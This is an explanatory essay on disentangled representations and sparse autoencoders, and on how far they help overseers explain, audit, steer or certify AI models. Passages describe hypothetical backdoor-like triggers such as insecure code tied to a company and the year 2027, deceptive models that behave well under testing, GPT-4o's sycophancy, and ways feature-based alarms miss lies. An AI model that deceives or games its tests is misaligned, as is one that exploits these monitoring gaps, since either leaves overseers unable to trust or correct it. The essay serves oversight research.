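Across all the encoders, the best predictor of accuracy was informativeness. Nai and colleagues measured this by how well a linear model could read the true factors from the code. When they compared each code with the five others closest to it in informativeness, being more disentangled helped only a little, and only during roughly the first 2,000 training steps.

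The word "informativeness" is slightly misleading here, because a linear model's success depends both on how much information a code contains and on how easily a simple predictor can extract it. Eastwood and colleagues measured these separately. Across 30 learned codes and 14 artificial tasks, ease of use had a correlation of 0.96 with the accuracy of linear predictors, while disentanglement had a much weaker one. A high correlation was likely, since the tasks were simple functions of the same factors used to measure ease of use. Still, the two studies agree with the rotation example. A typical learner does better when it can recover a factor with a simple formula, whether the formula uses one coordinate or all of them.

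### Fairness

A model's predictions can be accurate on average and still depend on something they shouldn't. In *On the Fairness of Disentangled Representations* (2019), Locatello, Abbati and colleagues tested whether disentangled codes reduce this problem. They took 12,600 of the models from the earlier study and trained classifiers to predict one factor, the target, from each model's code. Another factor stood in for a sensitive attribute, such as gender, and the classifiers' training data did not record it. They then measured how much the distribution of predictions shifted when they fixed the sensitive factor at different values. By this measure, a perfectly fair classifier would show no shift.

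The target and the sensitive factor were independent, so there was no statistical reason for the sensitive factor to affect predictions of the target. Even so, the shift reached 15% to 25% on five of the seven data sets. It was smaller for more disentangled codes according to five of the six disentanglement measures.

Accuracy explained part of the link between disentanglement and fairness. The most accurate classifier for a given task was also fairer than a randomly chosen one 84.2% of the time. When Locatello and colleagues compared codes with similar accuracy, the link weakened, and on two data sets it disappeared for some of the measures.

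The remaining link makes sense because the classifiers were gradient-boosted trees, which split on one coordinate at a time. A tree can leave out the sensitive factor if it and the target have separate coordinates, but if the coordinates are mixed, each split that uses the target also uses some of the sensitive factor. A rotationally invariant learner should gain less from the separation. Nai and colleagues later found that informativeness was the best predictor on this fairness task too.

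Fairness is therefore a plausible benefit of separation, though a modest one on this evidence. The benefit is in how the classifier behaves, and it doesn't depend on anyone reading the code. The experiment involved no people, so it didn't test whether a person could use a separated code to find and remove an unfair influence.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has concentrated on new combinations of familiar factors, where Higgins and colleagues had expected separation to help.

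In *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested whether giving networks a perfectly separated code was enough for them to handle new combinations of familiar values. The networks received a horizontal coordinate x and a vertical coordinate y and had to draw a blurred spot at that point. During training they saw every value of x and every value of y, but no combinations from a square in the middle of the image. When asked for a spot inside the square, they typically drew several spots, as though overlaying memorized images with the right x on others with the right y.

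Measurements inside the networks showed that later layers mixed x and y again. The networks could draw spots in the missing region when Liang and colleagues changed the architecture or the training examples so that the networks had to represent x and y separately in the pixels. Separating features at one layer does not control what later layers do with them, so a person who reads only that layer could be wrong about how the network uses those features.

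*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) describes the evidence linking disentanglement to this kind of generalization as mixed or limited. It works in the reverse direction, starting with a model that handles new combinations and working out what its representation must look like. The requirement in the title is weaker than disentanglement, because two directions can be orthogonal, or perpendicular, without lining up with the coordinates. In the code rotated by 45 degrees, position lies along (0.71, 0.71) and brightness along (−0.71, 0.71). These directions are perpendicular, but each coordinate changes with both position and brightness.

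*Winner-Take-All bottlenecks enforce disentangled symbolic representations in multi-task learning* (2026) reports a more positive result. The researchers trained a network on several tasks at once, with a layer that pushed it towards a separated code. They then trained a small network on a new task, using either this code or an entangled one. With 4,400 examples, the network using the entangled code scored 0.973 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, clearly below the one using the separated code. On a test that demanded stronger generalization, its score dropped to 0.917 and the gap widened. Some of the advantage may come from the earlier tasks, which supplied labels as well as encouraging separation.

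*Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* (2026) also reports that its method makes better use of scarce labels. On pictures of 3D shapes, classifiers trained on the method's codes with 100 labels kept 89.0% of the accuracy they reached with 10,000, compared with 86.3% for a rival method. But both methods are designed to produce separated codes, so the result doesn't show whether separated codes work better than mixed ones. The classifiers were also gradient-boosted trees, which are among the learners most likely to benefit from separated codes.

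Together, the newer results suggest that separation can help a model, depending on the learner, the number of labels and how later layers use the representation.

### From the learner to the overseer

No person used a code to do a job in any of these experiments. A null result with an ordinary neural network is especially weak evidence about human readers, because the network may perform almost as well after a rotation that turns one meaningful coordinate into 64 meaningless ones. A person who inspects coordinates one by one is more like a decision tree. The positive results don't show that a code helps people either, because a learner can benefit from a coordinate that nobody understands.

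The results are more relevant to an overseer who trains a classifier on a model's activations, for example to flag harmful requests. The same conditions should apply to that classifier, because it is also a learner. Separated features could help if labelled examples are scarce, the concept corresponds to a few features and the classifier favours solutions that use few of them. With plenty of labels, there is little reason to expect separated features to do better than an ordinary linear probe, which can find the direction (0.71, 0.71) as easily as (1, 0).

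However, an overseer who doesn't yet know what to look for can't train a probe and would have to start by examining the coordinates themselves. The difference between one coordinate and 64 could matter a great deal to that overseer, even if it doesn't affect the model's accuracy.

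## What could separated features let an overseer do that accuracy cannot?

A test score measures how often a model is right, but an overseer may also need to know why. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a model that predicted the risk of dying from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk than others. This matched the records because doctors had treated asthmatic patients more aggressively, so fewer of them died. But if a hospital used the model to decide who needed urgent care, those patients would get less of it, and its predictions for them would become wrong. An overseer could discover this problem from a readable feature for asthma with a visible effect on the predicted risk, but not from more test data of the same kind.

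The general argument for separated features has three premises:

1. Models with equal test scores can work differently inside, and the differences can affect what they do in situations nobody has tested.
2. If a model's activations split into separate features, a person can examine them one at a time.
3. If a list of a model's features is complete and a dangerous feature is not on it, the model does not have that feature.

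An overseer needs only premises 1 and 2 to find a problem, but also needs premise 3 to certify that a model is free of one.

### Equal outputs, different internals

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares pairs of networks that draw the same picture. Each network takes a pixel's horizontal position, vertical position and distance from the centre and returns the pixel's colour, and running it at every pixel produces the whole picture. Each hidden neuron also has a value at every pixel, so the researchers could display each neuron as a picture and see how the network builds its output.

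One of the networks draws a skull. It came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by picking the ones they liked. Its ancestors drew symmetrical pictures long before any of them drew a skull. Kumar and colleagues trained a second network with the same architecture, starting from random weights and using gradient descent, to reproduce the skull, and its picture looks identical to the original.

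In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists, and different neurons correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network shows no symmetry until its output layer, and many of its neurons display patterns that look nothing like a skull. Changing one weight in the Picbreeder network can alter the height of the mouth or make the skull wink, while changing one in the trained network produces meaningless distortions. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured, meaning that several disconnected mechanisms implement one concept, and entangled, meaning that changing one thing also changes others that should be independent of it.

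Kumar and colleagues tested whether the trained network looked disorderly only because its features were rotated, like the mixed codes that a linear predictor can use perfectly well. They displayed combinations of neurons instead of single ones, and changed the weights in random directions instead of one at a time. The trained network still looked disorderly, while the Picbreeder skull still changed in sensible ways.

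This example supports only half of premise 1. Each picture shows the network's output for every pixel, so no untested input remains on which the two networks could disagree. They differ in how they respond when someone changes their weights. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes such networks as equivalent on observed data but not under intervention. This difference matters to anyone who plans to edit a model or train it further, but it doesn't show that two models with equal scores will treat a new input differently.

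*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) provides better evidence for the other half. It examined models that scored equally well on ordinary test data and found that their behaviour on stress tests of practical requirements varied with arbitrary choices such as the random seed. This problem appeared in every application it examined.

Kumar and colleagues also give an example from GPT-3, a language model released in 2020. Asked for the total of 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, it answered correctly in all three trials. Asked the same about 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it wrongly answered 10 in all three. They infer that it added office supplies and animals by different mechanisms. Six trials are not much evidence, and the error was visible in the answers, so nobody had to look inside the model to find it. GPT-4 is a harder case because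 it no longer made this mistake. An overseer could not tell from correct answers alone whether it had a single way of adding that worked for everything or several separate ones that covered more cases.

It is unclear how common fractured representations are. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) reports evidence that transformers, the architecture behind most language models, tend to represent independent things separately. The researchers trained transformers on sequences generated by several independent processes. In one experiment, representing the processes jointly would have needed 242 dimensions, while representing them separately needed only 10. Five processes with three states each would give these figures, since 3⁵ − 1 = 242 and 5 × 2 = 10. The first premise requires only that an overseer cannot tell from scores which kind of representation a model has. If transformers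 usually keep independent things separate, fewer models will have hidden fractures, but an overseer would still have to look inside a particular model to find out whether it has them.

### Examining parts one at a time

Looking inside a model is useful only if a person can understand what is there. Olah explains why this depends on separating the parts in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022). The number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the number of ways they can vary. Twenty features that are each on or off have 1,048,576 combinations. A person who can study the features separately has 20 to understand, plus 190 pairs if every feature can interact with every other.

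Olah compares understanding a neural network to working out what a compiled computer program does without its source code. The program's memory is a long string of bits, and an engineer makes progress by dividing it into variables and working out what each one stands for. The engineer can't learn much from the instruction "y = x + 5" without knowing what x and y are. Similarly, a network's weight describes how one activation affects another, so understanding the weight requires knowing what both activations represent. Olah concludes that researchers must be able to break activations into pieces they can understand independently. Single neurons don't have to be readable, though the work is much easier when they are.

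Separated features save an auditor less work when a behaviour depends on a combination of them. Suppose a model writes insecure code only when one feature indicates that the user works for a particular company and another indicates that the year is 2027. Each feature looks harmless on its own, so an auditor who reads them one by one could miss the problem. To find it, the auditor would have to study how the features interact in later layers.

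Olah finds it unsatisfactory to define a feature as a property that people can name, because a network may use properties that nobody understands yet. Olah prefers to define features as the independent units into which a representation can be divided. This is probably a better definition for science, but a correct list of features could then include some that an overseer can't interpret.

### Enumerative safety

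*Toy Models of Superposition* proposes a more ambitious use of separated features, called enumerative safety. If people could list every feature in a model, they could make claims about all of them, for example that none serves to manipulate users. The paper describes this as a significant step towards showing that certain kinds of circuit don't exist. A full list might also reveal problems that nobody had thought to look for. In a network without superposition, features line up with neurons, so listing the neurons would be enough. Superposition makes this impossible, which is one reason the paper gives for its importance to safety.

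A missing entry shows that a model lacks a dangerous behaviour only if the list includes every feature and the descriptions are right. The behaviour must also have its own feature, unlike the insecure code in the example above, and the list must still hold for inputs that differ from those the researchers used to build it.

Completeness alone is hard to achieve. Suppose a model has ten dangerous features, and a method lists each one independently with probability 0.95. The probability that it lists all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60.

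| Chance of listing each feature | Chance of listing all ten | Chance of listing at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | almost 1 |
| 0.995 | 0.95 | almost 1 |

If a model has ten dangerous features, a method that misses each one half the time will almost certainly reveal at least one, which may be enough to stop a company from releasing the model. To be 95% sure of finding all ten, the method has to catch each one 99.5% of the time.

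In practice, the misses would probably not be independent. A sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary text has little chance to learn features that it rarely activates, so the autoencoder may miss several rare features together. At one extreme, the method lists either all ten features or none, and the chance of a full list is 0.95, the same as the chance of listing any one feature. At the other extreme, the method never misses two features at once, and the chance of a full list falls to 0.50.

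An incomplete search can still provide evidence of absence. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous feature, and the search would find that feature 95% of the time if it were present. If the search finds nothing, the probability falls to 0.01/(0.01 + 0.80), or about 1.2%. If the search would find the feature only 3% of the time, the probability falls only to 19.5%.

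The 3% figure is an estimate based on *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), in which Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, wrote that the company had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. The chance of finding a particular feature would be higher than 3% if the model used it often, and lower if it was rare.

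*Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* asks whether people would have to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model before they could rule out deception. One commenter suggested that if people understood 99.9% of a model, they could avoid the question by running only that part, which would leave out anything hidden in the rest. Others replied that existing explanations account for at most 20% to 50% of the small parts of models they address. An SAE's reconstruction could also carry information that the labels on its latents don't capture, for example in the exact strength of each latent.

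### Which properties each job needs

People might want five properties from a set of features: completeness, faithfulness, causal use by the model, stability, and a meaning that a person can grasp. A feature is stable if it turns up again when researchers repeat the extraction with a different random seed. Different jobs require different properties, and whether extracted features have them is a separate, empirical question.

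| Job | Needs most | Can often do without |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining one decision | Graspable meaning, faithfulness, causal use | A complete list |
| Finding a problem | Graspable meaning | Completeness, stability |
| Ruling a problem out | All five | None |
| Steering | Causal use | A complete list, an exact account of meaning |

Suppose an inspector wants to know why a model rejected a loan application, and a latent labelled "recent missed payments" is active. The latent helps explain the rejection only if its label is accurate and it contributed to the decision. A model can represent a fact about an applicant without using it, so even an accurate label could give the inspector a plausible but wrong reason. The inspector needs to know only about the features that affected this decision. Stability matters if a second SAE would suggest a conflicting reason, because the explanation might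 then reflect the SAE more than the model.

An auditor searching for problems can accept much weaker evidence, because there are other ways to check a lead. If a latent seems to track flattery, the auditor can write prompts that invite flattery or search the training data for examples of it. Once those checks confirm the problem, it no longer matters whether the latent's label was slightly wrong. Instability might help here, since two SAEs that learn different features give the auditor two chances to find something. The main drawback of unreliable features is the time auditors spend on false leads.

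An overseer can't use these shortcuts to rule out a problem. If a second run lists a feature that the first one missed, the first list was incomplete. Agreement between the runs is weaker evidence that the list is complete, because both may have missed the same rare features.

To steer a model, a developer needs a direction that reliably changes the target behaviour. They can measure its effect directly, so they don't need a correct theory of what it represents. The direction must also leave other behaviour unchanged. In a hypothetical example from Kumar and colleagues, the neurons that change hair colour in an image generator also change the leaves in the background. Removing a behaviour is harder than adding one. If a model produces deceptive answers by different mechanisms in different situations, suppressing one mechanism leaves the others working. The developer then needs to find every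 feature involved in deception, though not every feature in the model.

### When a test is not enough

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, argue that people need explanations when they can't fully specify what they want from a system. Nobody can list every situation in which a complex system might fail, or turn every idea of fairness into a formula. Developers may optimize a clinical system to lower cholesterol without accounting for whether patients will follow the treatment. People don't need explanations when mistakes have only minor consequences, or when a system has proved reliable in practice, as postal code sorting has.

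On this view, separated features could help most when an overseer can't write a test for what they care about. Doshi-Velez and Kim also argue that the best evidence for an explanation method comes from people using it for a real task. A formal measure such as sparsity can replace tests with people once such tests have validated it. Disentanglement scores and SAE sparsity are formal measures of this kind, so good results on them don't yet show that an overseer benefits.

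Lipton objects that "interpretability" means several things. It can mean that a person can work through a model's whole calculation, understand each of its parts, or know how its training algorithm behaves. It can also mean that a person receives an explanation after the fact that doesn't describe the calculation. Lipton asks researchers to choose one meaning and defend it. Separated features can meet this request because they are meant to make each part understandable. They don't make the whole calculation easy to follow, because someone who can read any one of a million latents still can't keep them all in mind.

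Lipton also warns that explanations designed to satisfy people can be plausible but misleading. Crediting admissions decisions to "leadership", for instance, can disguise racial or gender discrimination. Researchers who choose among SAEs by how sensible the latents look may select for convincing explanations, even though the SAE's training objective doesn't reward them.

Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, questions whether opacity is the real problem, since people usually want interpretability for the sake of another goal, such as avoiding discrimination, and there may be other ways to achieve that goal. An employer could compare a hiring model's decisions across groups without understanding how the model works. This objection is strong where such a test exists, but someone has to think of the groups to compare, and there is no direct test for problems that nobody has thought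 of yet. Doshi-Velez and Kim mention gender bias in word embeddings, which nobody intended and which people noticed only after it had appeared in the data.

Krishnan also argues that a causal account of a decision does not justify it. In a passage quoted in Pedeferri's 2021 summary of *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan compares giving such an account to describing how your neurons are firing when someone asks for your reasons. This is a good point about rejected loan applicants, who may be owed a justification. But an auditor looking for a hidden goal needs the causal account, because a model's stated reasons may not be what caused its behaviour. Krishnan acknowledges that the paper does not make a decisive case for abandoning the concept of interpretability.

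*Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) argues that the search for internal mechanisms is worthwhile because people can't test every input. Its example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. If someone sticks a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP may classify the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests would not have predicted this. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond both to images of things and to written words, which makes the mistake easy to explain and anticipate.

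Critics say that large models such as GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, are too complex for this approach. Kästner and Crook reply that the same patterns recur throughout a network, and that a useful explanation need not cover every parameter. That is a good answer for cases like CLIP's mistake, but not for enumerative safety, which requires a complete list of features. They also respond to the worry that people lack concepts for what models represent, saying that scientists regularly invent new ones. They accept that the work is expensive and may be worthwhile only when the stakes are high.

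Amodei argues for looking inside models that might deceive people, because a deceptive model could behave well whenever someone tests it, and compares relying on its behaviour to asking people whether they are terrorists. Amodei hopes for a "brain scan" that would detect a wide range of problems, and reports that Anthropic aims to detect "most model problems" reliably by 2027. Detecting most problems is a much weaker standard than certifying that a model has none. A method with an independent 95% chance of catching each of ten problems would detect most of them, but would miss at least one about 40% of the time.

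*Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* agrees that a model would find it harder to fake its internal workings than its behaviour. But it objects that people who make Amodei's argument hold behavioural tests to a standard that interpretability can't meet either. It recommends combining imperfect methods that fail in different ways. Suppose behavioural tests miss 10% of hidden goals and a feature-based audit misses 50%. If their misses are independent, using both would miss 5%, so adding the much weaker audit would halve the failures. The gain would be smaller if both methods tended to miss the same goals.

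*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* objects more broadly that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they can probably do better without it. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, concedes part of this for safety. When GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed from its behaviour, and developers corrected it by changing its later training and its instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody did this by analysing the model's internals. Potts would therefore rely mainly on adversarial behavioural testing in the near term. But Potts expects those tests to start failing as the stakes rise and conditions become more adversarial, and would invest in interpretability now to prepare.

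## Do the extracted features correspond to real, separate concepts?

A readable feature helps an overseer only if its label is true of the model. Researchers check this by testing whether people, or language models standing in for them, can predict what a feature does. They also plant known features in artificial data and see whether an extraction method finds them. The results suggest that sparse autoencoders pick up some real structure but miss much of it, and that their latents are often not the separate concepts their labels imply.

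### Tests with people

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (Ross, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people could use a disentangled code, which the founding papers on disentanglement never did. Participants saw a starting image and a target image. They moved sliders, one for each coordinate of the code, until the two images matched closely enough, and they could skip a question after trying for 30 seconds.

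Fifteen participants used three codes for pictures of hearts, ovals and squares. They solved 75% of the questions with a code that the researchers built from the true factors, 51% with the partly separated code of a VAE, and 15% with the entangled code of a plain autoencoder. Separation helped people here, but the best code was handmade, so the result doesn't show that a training method can produce one as good.

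A simpler test did not show this difference. Participants looked at an example and guessed whether one hidden coordinate was low, medium or high, with other examples for comparison. When the examples were line graphs, people got 81% right with the entangled code and 65% with the separated one. Interviews suggested that this was because participants matched pictures by eye without working out what the coordinate meant. Some separated coordinates were also hard to judge, because a wave shifted by a full cycle looks the same as one that hasn't moved.

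In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested 767 individual units in nine image models. For each unit, crowd workers saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images activated it more. They chose correctly about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Units in the newer and larger models were no easier to interpret than those in a model from almost a decade earlier.

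Those two new images were the most extreme in the data set. When the researchers drew them from the 99th percentile of activations instead, accuracy fell sharply, and almost to chance for participants whose reference images were synthesised to activate the unit. So people could recognise what a unit responds to most strongly, but this told them much less about its other responses. Any label based only on a feature's strongest examples can have the same problem.

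Testing features with human participants is also expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing the roughly 7,000 units of one small model would cost about $25,000. SAEs often have tens of thousands of latents, so researchers mostly use language models as judges instead.

### Automated scoring

Once a language model has described a latent, a judge, also a language model, uses the description to predict the latent's activity on new passages. There are several versions of the judge's task:

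- In simulation, the judge predicts how active the latent is on every token, and the score is the correlation with the true values.
- In detection, the judge decides whether the latent is active anywhere in a passage.
- In fuzzing, some tokens carry marks, and the judge decides whether the marked tokens fit the description.

A low score can mean that the latent has no clear meaning or that the first model described it badly. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* therefore proposes measures that don't use a written description and compares them with human ratings.

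Scores also depend heavily on arbitrary choices. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored the same latents repeatedly while changing the source of the text, the random sample of passages, the model that wrote descriptions, and the wording. In Pythia-160M, a small language model, the random sample accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores, while the design of the SAE accounted for less than 7%. Average scores were fairly stable, but the top ten latents were not. For simulation and detection, the top tens from two random samples overlapped about as much as chance would predict, so an overseer who picks the "most interpretable" latents from one run is picking largely at random.

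Rewording a description made little difference to its simulation and detection scores, which suggests that these scores depend on the description's meaning. Fuzzing scores were unreliable even when only the wording changed.

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found a further problem with fuzzing on Neuronpedia, a public website that displays SAE latents with their descriptions. In passages where a latent is active, the site's software marks only the more strongly active tokens. In passages where it is inactive, the software marks as many tokens as were active at any strength, on average, in the active passages. Inactive passages therefore get more marks, an average of 3.6 compared with 1.9. A rule that only counts marks, given the number an inactive passage gets, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, while the language-model judges, which read the descriptions, reached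 0.838. A rule that wasn't given that number still beat the judges on 500 new latents, by 0.902 to 0.844.

Chen did not find that the judges used this shortcut, and removing it did not change the score level of the judge Chen retested. Descriptions also carry information. On passages without such clues, one judge's predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the latent's true activity when it used the right description, and 0.01 when it used another latent's description. Chen's finding shows that a score such as 0.84 means little on its own, because a method that ignores the description can score higher, but it doesn't show that published rankings of SAEs are wrong.

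### Why a high score does not show that a latent has one meaning

Zhang and Wang (2026) argue in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* that automated scores don't measure monosemanticity. The scores show whether someone can describe a latent's behaviour, not how many concepts the description contains. Suppose a latent is active on mentions of Socrates and on mentions of Los Angeles. A description that lists both lets a judge predict the latent perfectly, so it scores as well as a latent that responds only to Socrates. If descriptions can be any length, a latent with five unrelated meanings can get full marks.

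An incomplete description can score well too. If the latent is active on only one token in 10,000, a random sample of passages may include neither Socrates nor Los Angeles. A judge given the description "Socrates" will then correctly predict no activity in every passage.

In Zhang and Wang's alternative, descriptions have a length limit, and the judge must order three passages on which the latent has low, medium and high activity. Guessing would succeed one time in six. Zhang and Wang sampled more than 28,000 latents from over 600 SAEs and divided each SAE's latents into four groups by their average share of the SAE's total activity. Judges got the order right 61.8% of the time for the group with the largest share and 64.1% of the time for the rest.

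This difference is small, but it affects the latents that an inspector will see most often. The test still relies on a language model as judge, and a length limit can't determine what counts as one concept. "Letters or digits in encoded text" could be one concept or two, and Zhang and Wang accept that the answer depends on the level of detail someone chooses. Their main argument holds despite these difficulties, because being predictable and having a single meaning are different properties.

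### Tests with known features

Earlier tests on artificial activations with planted features typically used about two features per dimension. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made the problem harder by planting 3,200 features, each a random direction in a 100-dimensional space. Each activation was a sum of about 20 of these features. They trained four SAE designs on the data, gave each the correct numbers of total and active latents, and counted how many of the planted features had a close match among the latents.

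In the more realistic version of the test, the most common features appeared in about one activation in 16, and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance in the activations, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7 to 9%.

These figures are compatible because, with frequencies spread in this way, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity, and the rarer half account for less than 1%. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations well while missing most features, and the ones it misses are the rare ones. This is a serious problem for an auditor, because a model may act on a hidden goal or use a dangerous skill only occasionally.

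Rarity is only part of the explanation. When every feature was equally common, the same three designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200 features, while TopK found 99.9%. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on the number of active latents per input leaves less room for alternative solutions. The artificial features were also independent of one another, unlike a real model's features.

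### Comparison with partly random SAEs

Korznikov and colleagues then tested on real language models whether standard benchmarks could distinguish a trained SAE from one with random parts. One variant had random decoder directions that never changed during training. Another had random encoder weights, so which inputs activated each latent was largely a matter of chance. In a third, the decoder directions could move at most 37 degrees from their random starting points. The table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google.

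| Test | Fully trained | Decoder near random start | Random decoder | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Accuracy in identifying a concept from one latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The fully trained SAE scored 0.90 on automated interpretability, and the one whose decoder stayed near its random starting values scored 0.88. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good results on these benchmarks are not enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful features.

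That conclusion is sound, but the results don't show that random SAEs are as good as trained ones. The main comparison uses whichever random variant scored best on each test, and no single variant did well on all of them. Across several models and layers, fully trained SAEs had a statistically significant advantage in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for identifying concepts and 20 of 30 for changing facts.

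The most successful variant was also less random than it sounds. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given concept. A latent that turns 37 degrees towards the concept reaches a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with it, compared with close to 0 for an untrained latent and 1 for a perfect match. A latent can therefore learn a good deal within the 37-degree limit. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not a verdict against SAEs.

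### Splitting

Feature splitting happens when several narrow latents divide up a concept that one latent could represent. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied how SAEs represent the first letter of a word, where the right answer is always known. In one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, they found one latent for words starting with a lower-case "l" and another for those starting with a capital "L". A probe that used both latents identified words starting with either letter form much better than a probe that used only one.

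Chanin and colleagues don't regard this as necessarily a problem, since both latents are easy to recognise and some tasks may need the distinction.

Other duplicates are harder to notice. Zhang and Wang describe two latents that were active in different contexts, one on "the" and the other mostly on possessives such as "whose". The first activated 316 times and the second 57 times, with only seven activations in common. Yet their decoder directions were similar, and adding either to the model's activations raised the model's score for the word "aim" by about the same amount. Someone who read only the latents' descriptions would think they did different things.

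### Absorption

In feature absorption, a latent appears to track a general concept but does not activate in some cases where the concept applies, because a more specific latent activates instead. Chanin and colleagues found a latent that seemed to represent "starts with S". It activated on most words that start with S, but not on "short". The SAE had a separate latent for "short", whose decoder direction included some of the "starts with S" direction.

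The model still used the missing information. Switching off the "short" latent made the model much less likely to give S as the word's first letter. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" part from that latent, switching it off had no significant effect.

The sparsity penalty encourages an SAE to merge concepts that occur together. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions, each present at strength 1. An SAE with a separate latent for each concept needs two active latents, and its L1 penalty is 1 + 1 = 2. If the "short" latent instead points halfway between the two directions, it can reconstruct the same activation alone at a strength of √2, which lowers the penalty to about 1.41. The reconstruction is perfect either way because the word "short" always starts with S.

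Chanin and colleagues confirmed this explanation with artificial data. An SAE recovered four independent features perfectly, but absorption appeared when one feature occurred only with another. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing an SAE's size or sparsity did not remove it.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

Bricken and colleagues had conjectured that a large enough dictionary would recover a model's "true features". In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether larger dictionaries get closer to one complete set of basic units. They compared SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents for the language model GPT-2 Small.

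"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" describes an experiment that added latents (learned features) from a larger sparse autoencoder (SAE) to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the added latent carried information that the smaller SAE had missed, and if it got worse, the latent duplicated something already there. The larger SAEs contained both kinds of latent, and the first kind shows that the smaller SAEs were incomplete.

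However, the larger dictionaries did more than add missing concepts. Leask and colleagues give an example with three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and describe a blue square with two of them. A larger SAE can use nine, one for each combination, and describe the blue square with one. The sparsity penalty favours the second solution, even though it no longer has a latent for "blue".

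Something similar happens in real SAEs. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of an existing one to see whether the first SAE's latents were made of simpler parts. A latent for "Einstein" broke down into parts including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Many of these parts resembled latents in smaller SAEs.

The units an SAE learns depend on its random seed as well as its size. Zhang and Wang cite earlier work in which SAEs trained from different random seeds shared only about 30% of their features. As in the impossibility theorem for disentangled codes, the data fit several solutions, and the training method determines which one is found. The latents can still be meaningful. "Blue" and "blue square" can both be accurate descriptions, but neither of the dictionaries that contain them is the only correct list of what the model represents.

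### Which uses suffer most

Each fault does the most damage to one of three uses: inspecting a decision, auditing or steering.

| Fault | Use it damages most | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A label that hides or combines several meanings | Inspection | The inspector may give the wrong reason for a decision |
| Units that change with dictionary size or random seed | Inspection | Two SAEs may explain the same decision differently |
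| Missing rare features | Auditing | Unwanted behaviour may depend on them |
| Absorption | Auditing | A silent latent does not show that the concept is absent |
| Splitting | Steering | Suppressing one latent leaves the others active |

Absorption could also interfere with steering, mainly when a developer wants to remove a concept. Switching off the "starts with S" latent would leave in place the information that "short" starts with S. Adding the concept should be easier, because the general latent's decoder direction was still correct in the artificial example. Strengthening a latent like "Einstein" carries a different risk, since it could also make a model more likely to mention Germany.

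Absorption is worst for auditing when someone uses a latent as an alarm. Suppose a latent labelled "deception" is active on most lies, but a narrower latent has absorbed lies about test results. An auditor who watches only the "deception" latent would miss every lie about test results. The alarm might still look reliable on average. For example, the "starts with S" latent scored 0.81 on F1, a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1.

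Defenders of SAEs can accept all of this and reply that many jobs don't need a perfect list of features. An auditor could learn from that same latent that the model keeps track of first letters, then train a probe to detect S more reliably. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. Zhang and Wang also cite an argument that SAEs are most useful for discovering concepts nobody specified in advance, even if other methods are better at detecting known ones. These are reasonable arguments for using SAEs to find leads, but not for using them to rule out a problem.

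Better training methods may reduce some of the faults. TopK's 43% recovery is a large improvement on 7 to 9%. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that this advantage comes from their artificial set-up, because partly random TopK SAEs also did well on real activations. But benchmarks that don't reliably distinguish trained SAEs from partly random ones can't show whether that suspicion is correct. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries of several sizes together, recovered slightly more of the moderately common features but missed some of the most common ones.

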